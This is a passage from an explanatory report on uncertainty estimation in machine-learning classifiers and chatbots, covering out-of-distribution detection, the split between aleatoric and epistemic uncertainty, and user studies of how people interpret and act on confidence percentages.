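*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) makes the same distinction for three categories. The probabilities can be balanced or lopsided, and either pattern can rest on much or little evidence. In the terms used here, the balance between categories is feature evidence, while the total amount of evidence is closer to familiarity.

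The 59 is an amount of evidence the network learned to output, not a count of similar X-rays. Training penalizes both wrong probabilities and evidence for wrong categories, so the total should shrink towards zero for a case the network can't classify correctly. Sensoy and colleagues illustrated this by rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified the digit as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high probabilities. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

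Later tests suggest that an evidential network can produce a useful confidence number without reliably indicating why that number is high or low. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that two evidential methods were considerably better than the others at ranking right answers above wrong ones on ImageNet, although they were also less accurate. But in *probly* (2026), the same two methods were among the worst at recognizing when images came from other collections.

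### Measuring novelty

Engineers call a case out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. To test out-of-distribution detection, they mix ordinary and novel cases, score each for novelty, and compute the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random novel case scores higher than a random ordinary one. The score can be the case's distance from the training data in feature space, or the network's lack of confidence in its top answer.

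Conformal prediction provides a score with a guarantee about false alarms. Suppose the developer sets aside 99 X-rays with known diagnoses and gives each a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest training image with the same diagnosis. The program then scores the new image under each possible diagnosis and finds what share of the 100 images, including the new one, are at least as strange as the new one. If the share is 3% for pneumonia and 1% for no pneumonia, the image's credibility is the larger share, 3%.

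If the new image came from the same source as the other 99, a credibility of 3% or less would occur at most 3% of the time, so a low credibility is a warning that something has changed. The standard conformal confidence is one minus the second-largest share. That share is 1% here, so the confidence is 99%. Together, 99% confidence and 3% credibility mean that the program has ruled out the alternative, but its top answer hardly fits either.

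The guarantee doesn't cover how many novel cases the method will catch. That number depends on the strangeness score. If that score measures only the network's lack of confidence in a diagnosis, an ambiguous image from the old scanner can get low credibility, and an image from the new scanner can get high credibility if the network is confident about it.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which arises because the case is ambiguous, and epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the model has not learned enough. More training data can reduce only the epistemic part.

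A common way to estimate them is to train several models on the same task and see whether they disagree. The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The entropy of the models' average probability then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

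The average of the entropies is the aleatoric part. The disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, is the epistemic part. Here is the calculation for four models that read the same X-ray:

| Probability of pneumonia from each model | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
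| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% | 60% | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |

The average is 50% in both of the first two rows, so a user who sees only that number can't tell the rows apart. In the first row, all the models rate the image as ambiguous. In the second, each model gives its answer with certainty, but the answers conflict.

Weak feature evidence roughly corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, and low familiarity to epistemic uncertainty. The match is only rough because ambiguity depends on what information the model gets. For example, a patch that is ambiguous on an X-ray may be clear once the doctor adds a blood test.

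Situational novelty doesn't correspond to either part of the formula. Four models trained on the old scanner may make the same mistake on the new one and all give 95%, in which case the two parts would both be small. In the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) listed four threats to a classifier: ambiguous features, noisy labels, sparse training data, and a category that was absent from training. Ambiguous features and noisy labels produce aleatoric uncertainty, and sparse data produces epistemic uncertainty. But if the category is missing, a standard classifier still has to divide 100% among the categories it has, not necessarily evenly.

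Li, Lu and colleagues support this with a thought experiment. With unlimited training data, a model's epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but cases from other sources would still exist. They saw the same tendency in a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they trained it on more images, its epistemic uncertainty became worse at detecting other objects, until it was hardly better than a single model's confidence. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also concludes, more formally, that detecting novel inputs is a different task from finding errors that a better model would avoid.

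### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that in a common type of neural network, confidence eventually rises, rather than falls, as cases become less familiar.

The units in a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. They divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every category changes at a constant rate. If an input keeps moving outwards in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that has no outer limit in that direction. There, the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening, so the softmax gives that category a probability that approaches 100%.

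For example, suppose one category's score is twice the distance from the starting point and another's equals the distance. The leading category's probability is 73% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant, can't fix this, because with a temperature of 2 the network reaches the same probabilities at twice the distance.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments. A network trained on ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 95% on new images of those objects, 80% on house numbers and 83% on random noise. They then trained a network to give low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but was still 76% on photos of 100 other kinds of object. The training lowered confidence on pictures that looked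 strange, but hardly changed it on new objects in ordinary-looking photos.

### When new things look familiar

New objects in ordinary-looking photos are harder to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls new categories that resemble the training categories a "familiarity trap" because classifiers tend to mistake them for known ones with high confidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues explain that a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own categories apart, and those may be useless for recognizing anything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, so training did not require it to learn how dogs differ from cats. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the known categories with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

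Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of novelty. Some ImageNet photos contain several objects, so more than one label fits and confidence is low even though the photos come from the same source as the training data. Confidence-based scores separated these photos from new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also often gave novel inputs high confidence. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with an alarm threshold that let 95% of ordinary images pass, on average more than 60% of the novel images also passed. A text classifier that was 96% accurate on its own data let through more than 90% of the examples from each of two other data sets.

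Such errors occur partly because many detectors respond to missing familiar features, not to new ones. A known object triggers many of the patterns a network has learned, and an unknown object usually triggers fewer, so the top score drops. The score also drops if something hides part of a known object, which causes a false alarm. If an X-ray shows textbook pneumonia next to a type of implant that was absent from the network's training data, the pneumonia keeps the score high and the detector misses the implant.

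Adding an "anything else" category helps only if its training examples resemble what turns up later. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models also help, but the improvement with size is slow. Even for the largest model tested, the features of familiar and novel images overlapped enough that no feature-based score could get within five points of a perfect AUROC on the hardest comparison.

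A good X-ray classifier should give the same diagnosis whichever scanner made the image, so its developer tries to keep differences between scanners from affecting its output. If that works, the classifier's features contain little information about the scanner, which makes them poorly suited to detecting that an image came from a new one. It makes more sense to use a separate detector for that, or to read the scanner's model name from the image file.

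### A test that holds distance constant

The clearest evidence that familiarity and novelty can differ comes from a study of wine. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemical measurements of white wine and tested whether the models' epistemic uncertainty could identify red wine. Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, so distance alone identified them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Several uncertainty methods did equally well.

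Wizgall and colleagues then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data:

| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| VLGP, a method based on Gaussian processes | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on both red and white wine | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last row shows that the red wines were still recognizably different, because they combined the measurements in unusual ways. A classifier trained on both kinds could learn to tell them apart, but methods trained only on white wine mostly missed the difference. Such methods could also miss an unusual X-ray if each of its features is common in the training data but the combination is new.

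The result also complicates the usual way of comparing uncertainty methods, because VLGP tracked the true epistemic uncertainty among white wines much better than the ensembles did, yet the ensembles were better at spotting the red wines at equal distance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty, but noted that this can depend on the kind of shift. A developer who wants to detect images from a new scanner should test detectors on a change of scanner, since success with another kind of novelty may not carry over.

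### Do aleatoric and epistemic estimates separate?

The entropy formula always gives separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they may not measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to 12 methods on ImageNet and compared how the two estimates ranked the images. The rank correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated, so images with high aleatoric uncertainty usually had high epistemic uncertainty too. On a smaller image collection, 11 of the 12 methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

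Some of this correlation is real. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a model has less data to learn from where images are ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this imbalance could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

Using two unrelated methods gave much better separation than splitting one number. The Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier correlated at only 0.15. The distance was also the best detector of corrupted images and was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed, which is how a measure of familiarity should behave. However, the distance method is tuned on examples of what it should detect. Here, the tuning images had the same corruptions at the same strength as the test images, and the method lost its lead when the corruption was one level stronger.

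Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a photograph, so a correlation can't show which estimate is wrong. Wizgall and colleagues avoided this problem by taking real inputs from 13 data sets and generating the outcomes from functions and noise they chose. They could then calculate how much of each kind of uncertainty a learner should have, and compare this with the estimates of 17 methods.

The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had an average correlation of 0.42. For most methods, the correlation between the two estimates was fairly close to the true value, between 0.33 and 0.57, but for one method it was 1.00. The problem looks less severe here than in the ImageNet study, though the comparison is loose because these models predicted quantities instead of categories.

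But even well-separated estimates could be poor. Across methods, the correlation with the true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part. Most methods measured how much plausible models disagree and missed errors that all those models share. For example, straight lines fitted repeatedly to curved data will agree closely and all be wrong in the same places.

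Low correlation is weak evidence that a method works, because two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. *HybridFlow* (2025) nevertheless presents low correlation as a sign of separation. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation did not necessarily give the most accurate estimates.

Training also affects how well the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that one method's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with aleatoric uncertainty when the network had already had general training on other data, but 0.312 when it was trained from scratch. The high correlation is a problem for practical systems because many developers start from a pretrained network.

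Newer designs give each kind of uncertainty its own part of the network. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part to predict errors that more learning could remove (epistemic uncertainty) and another to predict how ambiguous the correct label is (aleatoric uncertainty). On five sets of ambiguous cases, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimates followed disagreement between labellers, while the epistemic ones responded more to errors and to the amount of training data. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), epistemic uncertainty was higher for wrong predictions, while aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. These results suggest that developers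 can train a model to separate ambiguity from lack of learning, but they need suitable data, such as several people's labels for each case.

### Language models: known names and unknown facts

Outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in a frontier model's training text, because they can't see that text. Desai and colleagues found a simple substitute in their study of author identification. They gave a model only a person's name or username and asked how familiar the name was. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it had rated as well known, but only 20% of those by authors it had rated as moderately familiar. For authors it had rated as completely unknown, it identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts.

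More reasoning effort can raise accuracy even when familiarity is low. When Claude Fable 5.2 went from minimal to maximum reasoning effort, its accuracy on Reddit users it rated as slightly familiar rose from 8% to 38%. Its accuracy on users it rated as very familiar barely changed, from 88% to 89%. A familiarity score tested at one effort setting may therefore need retesting at another.

A self-rating of this kind is also only indirect evidence about the training text. An author could be famous from news reports even if the text contained little of their own writing. The same problem affects any internal signal that a name is well known, whether the model states it or a researcher reads it from the activations. A model may have processed thousands of pages about a medicine without encountering the dose for a child. If recognizing the name is enough to trigger an answer instead of "I don't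 know", the model may invent a dose and give it a high confidence number.

The signal can also be too low. A parent might use a foreign brand name that is rare in the training text, even though the model has plenty of information about the same medicine under its usual name. Kim and Kang found that models were less confident in a correct answer under an alternative name, which suggests that wording can have this effect.

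A researcher could test a familiarity signal by using an open model with searchable training text and counting both the mentions of each medicine and the statements of its dose. The useful cases are those where the two counts differ widely, such as a famous medicine whose dose is rarely stated. If the signal follows the number of mentions, users shouldn't treat it as evidence that the dose is right.

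If a regulator changes the maximum dose after the model's training ends, familiarity and evidence can both stay high. Only outside information, such as the date of the current leaflet, can show that the situation is new.

### Checking a source label

A developer who wants to report "60%, mainly because the scanner is new" should test the explanation as well as the 60%. A direct way to test it is to change one source of uncertainty on purpose and see which measures change.

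| Change | What should move | What else might move |
|---|---|---|
| Remove most of the training images that resemble the case, and retrain | Familiarity falls | The margin, because the program has learned less |
| Blur the cloudy patch | The evidence weakens | Distance and novelty scores, if all the training images were sharp |
| Photograph the same patients with the old scanner and the new one | Novelty rises | Familiarity, if it depends on contrast |
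| Keep the image but change the clinic it comes from | Novelty rises | No measure that uses only the image |

Each change needs a control. The developer should compare removing similar images with removing the same number of unrelated ones, since any loss of data can change a network. Blurring the patch should have a larger effect than blurring an area of the same size that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A second image from the old scanner shows how much the measures vary when nothing important has changed.

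The blur test is the easiest to misread. Blurring removes evidence, but it also hides familiar features, so a novelty detector may flag the image as new even though the situation is the same. A better version uses blurred images like those in the training data, or naturally ambiguous images on which doctors disagree.

Distances and margins have different units, so the developer should divide each change by that measure's standard deviation across patients. Suppose removing similar images changes the familiarity measure by 1.5 standard deviations, the margin by 0.4 and the novelty score by 0.1. The measures would then be well separated, even though the margin also changed. If all three changed by about 1.5, the three labels would all just mean low confidence.

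Some published tests use parts of this approach. Mucsányi and colleagues artificially increased epistemic uncertainty in their data, but the correlation between the two estimates hardly fell, so the entropy formula did badly on this check. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* describes a network that first predicts intermediate concepts and then uses them to choose an answer. Correcting the concepts with the highest epistemic uncertainty, those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty, or a random selection had different effects, which indicates that the two measures picked out different concepts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) proposes checking whether the measure that theory recommends for each task beats the alternative. For instance, aleatoric uncertainty should better predict disagreement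 between people who label the same image. None of these studies made all of the changes in the table to a single system.

The final check is whether the label is correct. Suppose the developer tests the program on 100 images from the new scanner and 100 blurred images from the old one. If the program labels 80 of the first group and 60 of the second "new scanner", it catches most of the scanner cases, but only 80 of the 140 labels in this test, or 57%, are right. The program is mostly detecting images that look odd, and a doctor who sees the label would often check the scanner when the real problem was a blurred image.

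## What do users take the number to mean, and what should they be taught?

A doctor who sees "60%" beside an X-ray, or a parent who sees "85% confident" beside a dose of fever medicine, has to decide what the number means before acting on it. Warren and colleagues studied how people in the United States interpret these numbers. In 2025 they interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151.

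### Four readings of one percentage

The first section mentioned the interviews, in which people saw mock replies about a medicine with high confidence (a label or "85%") or low confidence (a label or "30%"). Each of their four readings could lead our parent to treat the fever dose differently:

| What the user thinks 85% means | What the user might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would be serious |
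| 85% of the answer is right | Use most of it and look for the bad part |
| The answer closely matches its source | Trust it as much as they trust the source |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | Skip the check |

Several people switched between readings during an interview, so a developer can't just find out which one a user holds and design for that. The last reading is the most dangerous. One participant said high confidence would mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who thinks this way will check least when the number is highest, even if nothing has been verified.

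All eight participants were under 30. The interviews show that these readings exist, but not how common they are.

Most of the eight people preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nobody had told them how the chatbot calculated the number.

### Wanting the number without asking for it

The survey covered US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of verifying an answer. People more often searched online, looked at the chatbot's sources or read what others had written.

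That may be sensible, because an independent source is usually better evidence than a chatbot's opinion of its own answer. But it may also be because few people think of asking. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

Of the 1,000 people, 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. These figures are self-reported, and Warren and colleagues cite other research in which users often didn't open the sources a chatbot provided.

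### How much does a confidence label change people's minds?

In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. Some people saw no indicator, some saw only source icons, and the rest saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a sentence beside the sources. Everyone then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate").

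People rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 on average, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The difference is real but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even with low confidence, the average rating was closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate". When confidence was shown as a percentage, high was 85% and low was 30%, and there was no clear sign that this format affected ratings more than the others did. If people had taken 30% as the chance that the answer was right, they should have been much more doubtful.

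These figures compare high confidence with low confidence. Warren and colleagues also compared each type of indicator with an answer without one and found no clear difference in perceived accuracy, but that result is hard to interpret because each type included both high and low confidence, whose effects could cancel out.

People weren't good at spotting errors on their own either. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, the same gap as between answers marked high and low confidence. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of 500 mg, five times the correct dose. People rated medical answers slightly lower than the others, but they did so whether or not the dose was right.

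The researchers then told people whether the answer had been right. Trust, also on a five-point scale, rose by 0.45 after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most when the wrong answer had been given with high confidence. This may be partly because high confidence had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

The experiment probably can't show how people treat these numbers over months of use. Each participant saw one static example and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the label.

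### What models know and what people think they know

Confidence numbers would matter less if people could tell from the text which answers were doubtful. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, introduced in the first section, also tested whether people can. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task, so it contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the explanations did not convey. These are old models, and newer ones may write differently.

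People did respond to plain statements of doubt. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's estimates rose with each step. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They did this by reanalyzing ratings they had already collected, so the result simulates a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence.

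Better estimates didn't lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is much more useful to someone who can check another source.

A confidence number can also affect how sure people are of themselves. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes another experiment in which people who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone. Feedback on their results reduced this effect but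 didn't remove it.

People may also not realize that if a medicine chatbot withholds its least certain answers, the ones it does give should be more reliable on average. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people didn't seem to think an AI that sometimes refused to answer was any surer of its other answers.

### What does a 30% chance of rain mean?

People have misread the probabilities in weather forecasts for decades. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain means. Forecasters mean that it will rain on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's. About two-thirds of people in New York chose that meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain 30% of the time. Others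 thought it would rain in 30% of the region, and a few thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

Most people could restate the percentage as 3 in 10 but misunderstood what it was a percentage of. Chatbot users who take 85% confidence to mean that 85% of the answer is right are making much the same mistake as people who take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain in 30% of the region.

A psychiatrist described in the same paper used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters.

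Seeing the numbers regularly doesn't seem to teach people much. People who had been exposed to percentage forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to choose the right meaning, but the correlation was only 0.2. Some Italian websites explained that the number didn't refer to time or area. Most people in Milan still misread it, but few of them may have visited those sites. A later section covers whether deliberate teaching works better.

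The misreadings made little difference to when people would take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people took one on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for people who understood the forecast, 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. A chatbot user who takes "85%" to mean "already checked" could make a much more serious mistake.

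### How likely is "likely"?

Replacing the number with a word doesn't solve the problem. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of responses put "likely" between 65% and 75% and "almost certain" between 90% and 98%. That is fairly close agreement, but half of the responses fell outside each range. "Possible" is much less consistent. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

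In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes an online quiz in which over 5,000 people put numbers on 19 probability phrases. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40% to 50% chance. Some people contradicted themselves by ranking one phrase as more likely than another and then giving it a lower number. More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, so a chatbot that reports 83.2% is probably giving more detail than most readers use.

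The meaning of a word also depends on its context and on the reader's language and culture. People read the same phrase as a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one, so a "possible" headache may sound more likely than "possible" liver damage. *Lost in translation?* compared how people in Britain and China read the phrases in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were further from the official definitions.

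A chatbot may use words like "possible" and "probably" differently from the people reading them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 19 language models put "possible" at about 51% on average, and people put it at about 37%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values that people give to 115 expressions and used them to score the hedging of two models. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school maths. A user who reads a chatbot's "probably" as if a person had written it will often get a useful hint, but sometimes a misleading one.

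### Six lessons for users

These misreadings suggest what users need to learn.

**Users should find out what the number refers to.** Warren's participants disagreed about whether it covered the whole answer, part of the answer or how well the answer matched a source. If the chatbot doesn't explain, the user can ask it what would count as a wrong answer. Its reply may not describe how the number was produced, so the developer's documentation is a better source if it exists.

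**The number describes many similar cases.** An AI's 85% describes a group of answers, just as the percentage in a rain forecast describes a group of days, since a single day is either wet or dry. One person in Milan called this reading of a forecast "most absurd" because the forecast was about tomorrow.

**One error doesn't show that a 90% confidence number is wrong.** One interviewee said that a confident mistake would probably make them stop using AI. But even if a chatbot is right on 90% of the answers it marks 90%, and its errors are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one error in ten such answers. To judge the number, a user needs to count the errors over a larger set of answers. If the number were right, five or more errors in 20 answers marked 90% would happen only about 4% of the time.

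Users can reasonably lose more trust after a more confident error, because it is stronger evidence that the chatbot's numbers are inaccurate. Suppose a user suspects that the chatbot is right only 60% of the time, whatever number it gives. If so, an answer marked 90% has a 40% chance of being wrong instead of 10%, which makes an error four times as likely. For an answer marked 99%, an error is 40 times as likely (40% instead of 1%).

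**A high number doesn't mean the model checked its answer.** A model can write "95%" without opening a source. Even if it opened one, it may have misread it.

**Users should ask whether anyone has tested the number, and on what kind of questions.** People liked percentages because they seemed exact, but an untested percentage looks just like a tested one. A test on general-knowledge questions is also weak evidence that the number is reliable for questions about children's medicines. If there was no relevant test, the user should treat the number as a rough hint.

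**An answer can be likely to contain a mistake even when each of its claims is likely to be right.** Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. A user who thinks about the share of correct claims will expect 9.5 out of ten. But if the errors are independent, the chances multiply, as they did for the dose, the interval and the daily maximum, and all ten claims are right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This matters most for things like a recipe, a contract or a computer program, where one mistake can spoil the whole.

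### When is it worth checking?

Users also need to know what to do with the number. Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and an undetected error costs 60. If p is the chance that the answer is right, skipping the check costs (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile when that is more than 5 minutes, which means when

p < 1 − 5/60, or about 92%

At 95% confidence, skipping the check costs 3 minutes on average, so it is better to skip. At 85%, skipping costs 9 minutes, so it is better to check. For other tasks, the user can replace the 5 and the 60:

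| Question | Time to check | Cost of an error | Check if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which film to watch | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 33% |
| A spreadsheet formula | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 92% |
| A shop's opening hours | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 95% |
| A child's medicine dose | 5 minutes | As bad as losing 10,000 minutes | 99.95% |

The last row amounts to "always check", because a developer would need about 6,000 test answers with no errors to support a claim of 99.95%, and few users could be sure that such a test covered their case.

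The rule assumes the number is calibrated. When the medicine chatbot in the testing example gave 95% confidence, it was right only 85% of the time. On the task where a check takes 5 minutes and an error wastes 60, a user who skipped the check would therefore lose 9 minutes on average, rather than the 3 they expected. Users who know the tested rate should use it instead of the stated number.

It also assumes that checking catches every error. If it catches only 80%, the threshold is 1 − 5/(0.8 × 60), or about 90%. Checking is then slightly less worthwhile, and finding a second source may be better for a serious decision.

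The same arithmetic shows why discrimination matters to users. Earlier, we compared two calibrated systems that were each right on 700 of 1,000 answers. One gave every answer 70%, and its user does best to check them all, which takes 5,000 minutes. The other gave half its answers 95% and the rest 45%. Its user can check only the 45% answers, which takes 2,500 minutes, and accept the others, whose 25 errors lose the user 1,500 minutes. The total is 4,000 minutes, 1,000 fewer than with the first system.

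### Which lessons for whom?

None of these studies tested which lessons suit which users, so the advice here is a judgement. Casual users probably need to know what the number refers to, that it doesn't prove the answer was checked, and that they should check anything serious however high the number is. The advice to check builds on an existing habit, since 39% of the people in Warren's survey said that important or high-stakes subjects already prompted them to double-check. Casual users can also remember that 90% means about one error in ten. Few will calculate a threshold for each question, and most won't see enough answers on one topic to judge whether the numbers are calibrated.

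A pharmacist or lawyer who uses the same system every day needs all six lessons and the checking rule. They can ask the developer for test results on cases like theirs, keep a tally of errors, and agree with colleagues on a threshold for each task. They should also treat a long answer as a set of claims and check the ones that would do the most harm if wrong.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their expertise on a topic more highly were no better at judging the model's answers. Most participants were not specialists, so experts may do better, but professionals shouldn't assume they do without tracking how often their judgments are right.

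### Which wordings does the evidence favour?

The best evidence supports putting a number next to a phrase such as "very likely". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. One group read sentences from climate reports that used such phrases, with a separate table defining them. The other group saw the range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Both groups tended to read the phrases as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, but those who saw the range in the sentence came closer to the intended meaning, distinguished the phrases better and agreed more with each other, including across languages.

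The range given for a probability word should also match how people ordinarily use the word. When researchers based the ranges on everyday usage, about 40% of readers' interpretations fell within them, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Most interpretations still fell outside, so words are a poor replacement for numbers even when they are carefully defined.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating which group of cases a percentage refers to, and what it doesn't refer to. Their survey gives good reason to do this, but they didn't test the new wording. The results from Steyvers and colleagues favour a plain "I'm not sure" when the model's confidence is low. They also favour short explanations, because longer ones made people more confident without improving their judgement.

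A format's popularity is a weaker guide to choosing one. In Warren's experiment, people initially trusted a chatbot slightly more when it labeled its confidence "high" or "low" than when it gave a percentage. But half the indicators marked low confidence, and half the answers were wrong, so more trust wasn't necessarily an improvement.

For the fever dose, a developer could combine these findings like this:

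> This answer is likely right (about 85%). In tests on children's medicines, about 85 out of 100 doses with this rating matched the current leaflet. Nobody has checked this answer.

The middle sentence states the event and the group, and the last one is a warning to the parent not to skip the check. A developer could honestly write this only after running the tests described in it. They should also show it to some parents and ask what the 85% means, because people may read a sentence in four different ways even if it seems clear to its author.

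## Do calibrated numbers lead users to better decisions?

When a user and an AI disagree, the user should choose the answer that is more likely to be right. A calibrated number gives the AI's chance of being right, but even a user who knows exactly what "85%" means still has to estimate their own.

### Same AI, different confidence numbers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of changing an AI's stated confidence without changing the AI itself. They asked 126 people to judge whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After a person's first answer for each photo, an AI suggested a city and gave a confidence percentage, and the person then gave a final answer.

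The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Without help, people were right on 65.1% of the photos.

The researchers called the 70% version well calibrated because its average confidence matched its accuracy. Matching on average is a weaker condition than calibration at every confidence level.

Each person practised on ten photos, answered a survey and then did 30 more photos without feedback. The published rates imply the following counts for each group's 1,260 answers, assuming that people who changed an answer always switched to the AI's:

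| AI's average confidence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 147 | 65 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 238 | 88 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 236 | 145 | 7.2 points |

People shown overconfident numbers corrected about as many errors as the 70% group, but gave up far more right answers. Underconfident numbers led people to reject good and bad advice alike.

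One likely reason is that the overconfident AI never gave a number below 65%, because each number was within 15 points of the group's average. People were right about 65% of the time without help, so anyone who compared the AI's number with their own chances would rarely have had a reason to keep their answer.

Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right, and they trusted it about as much as the 70% group did.

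### Does a warning help?

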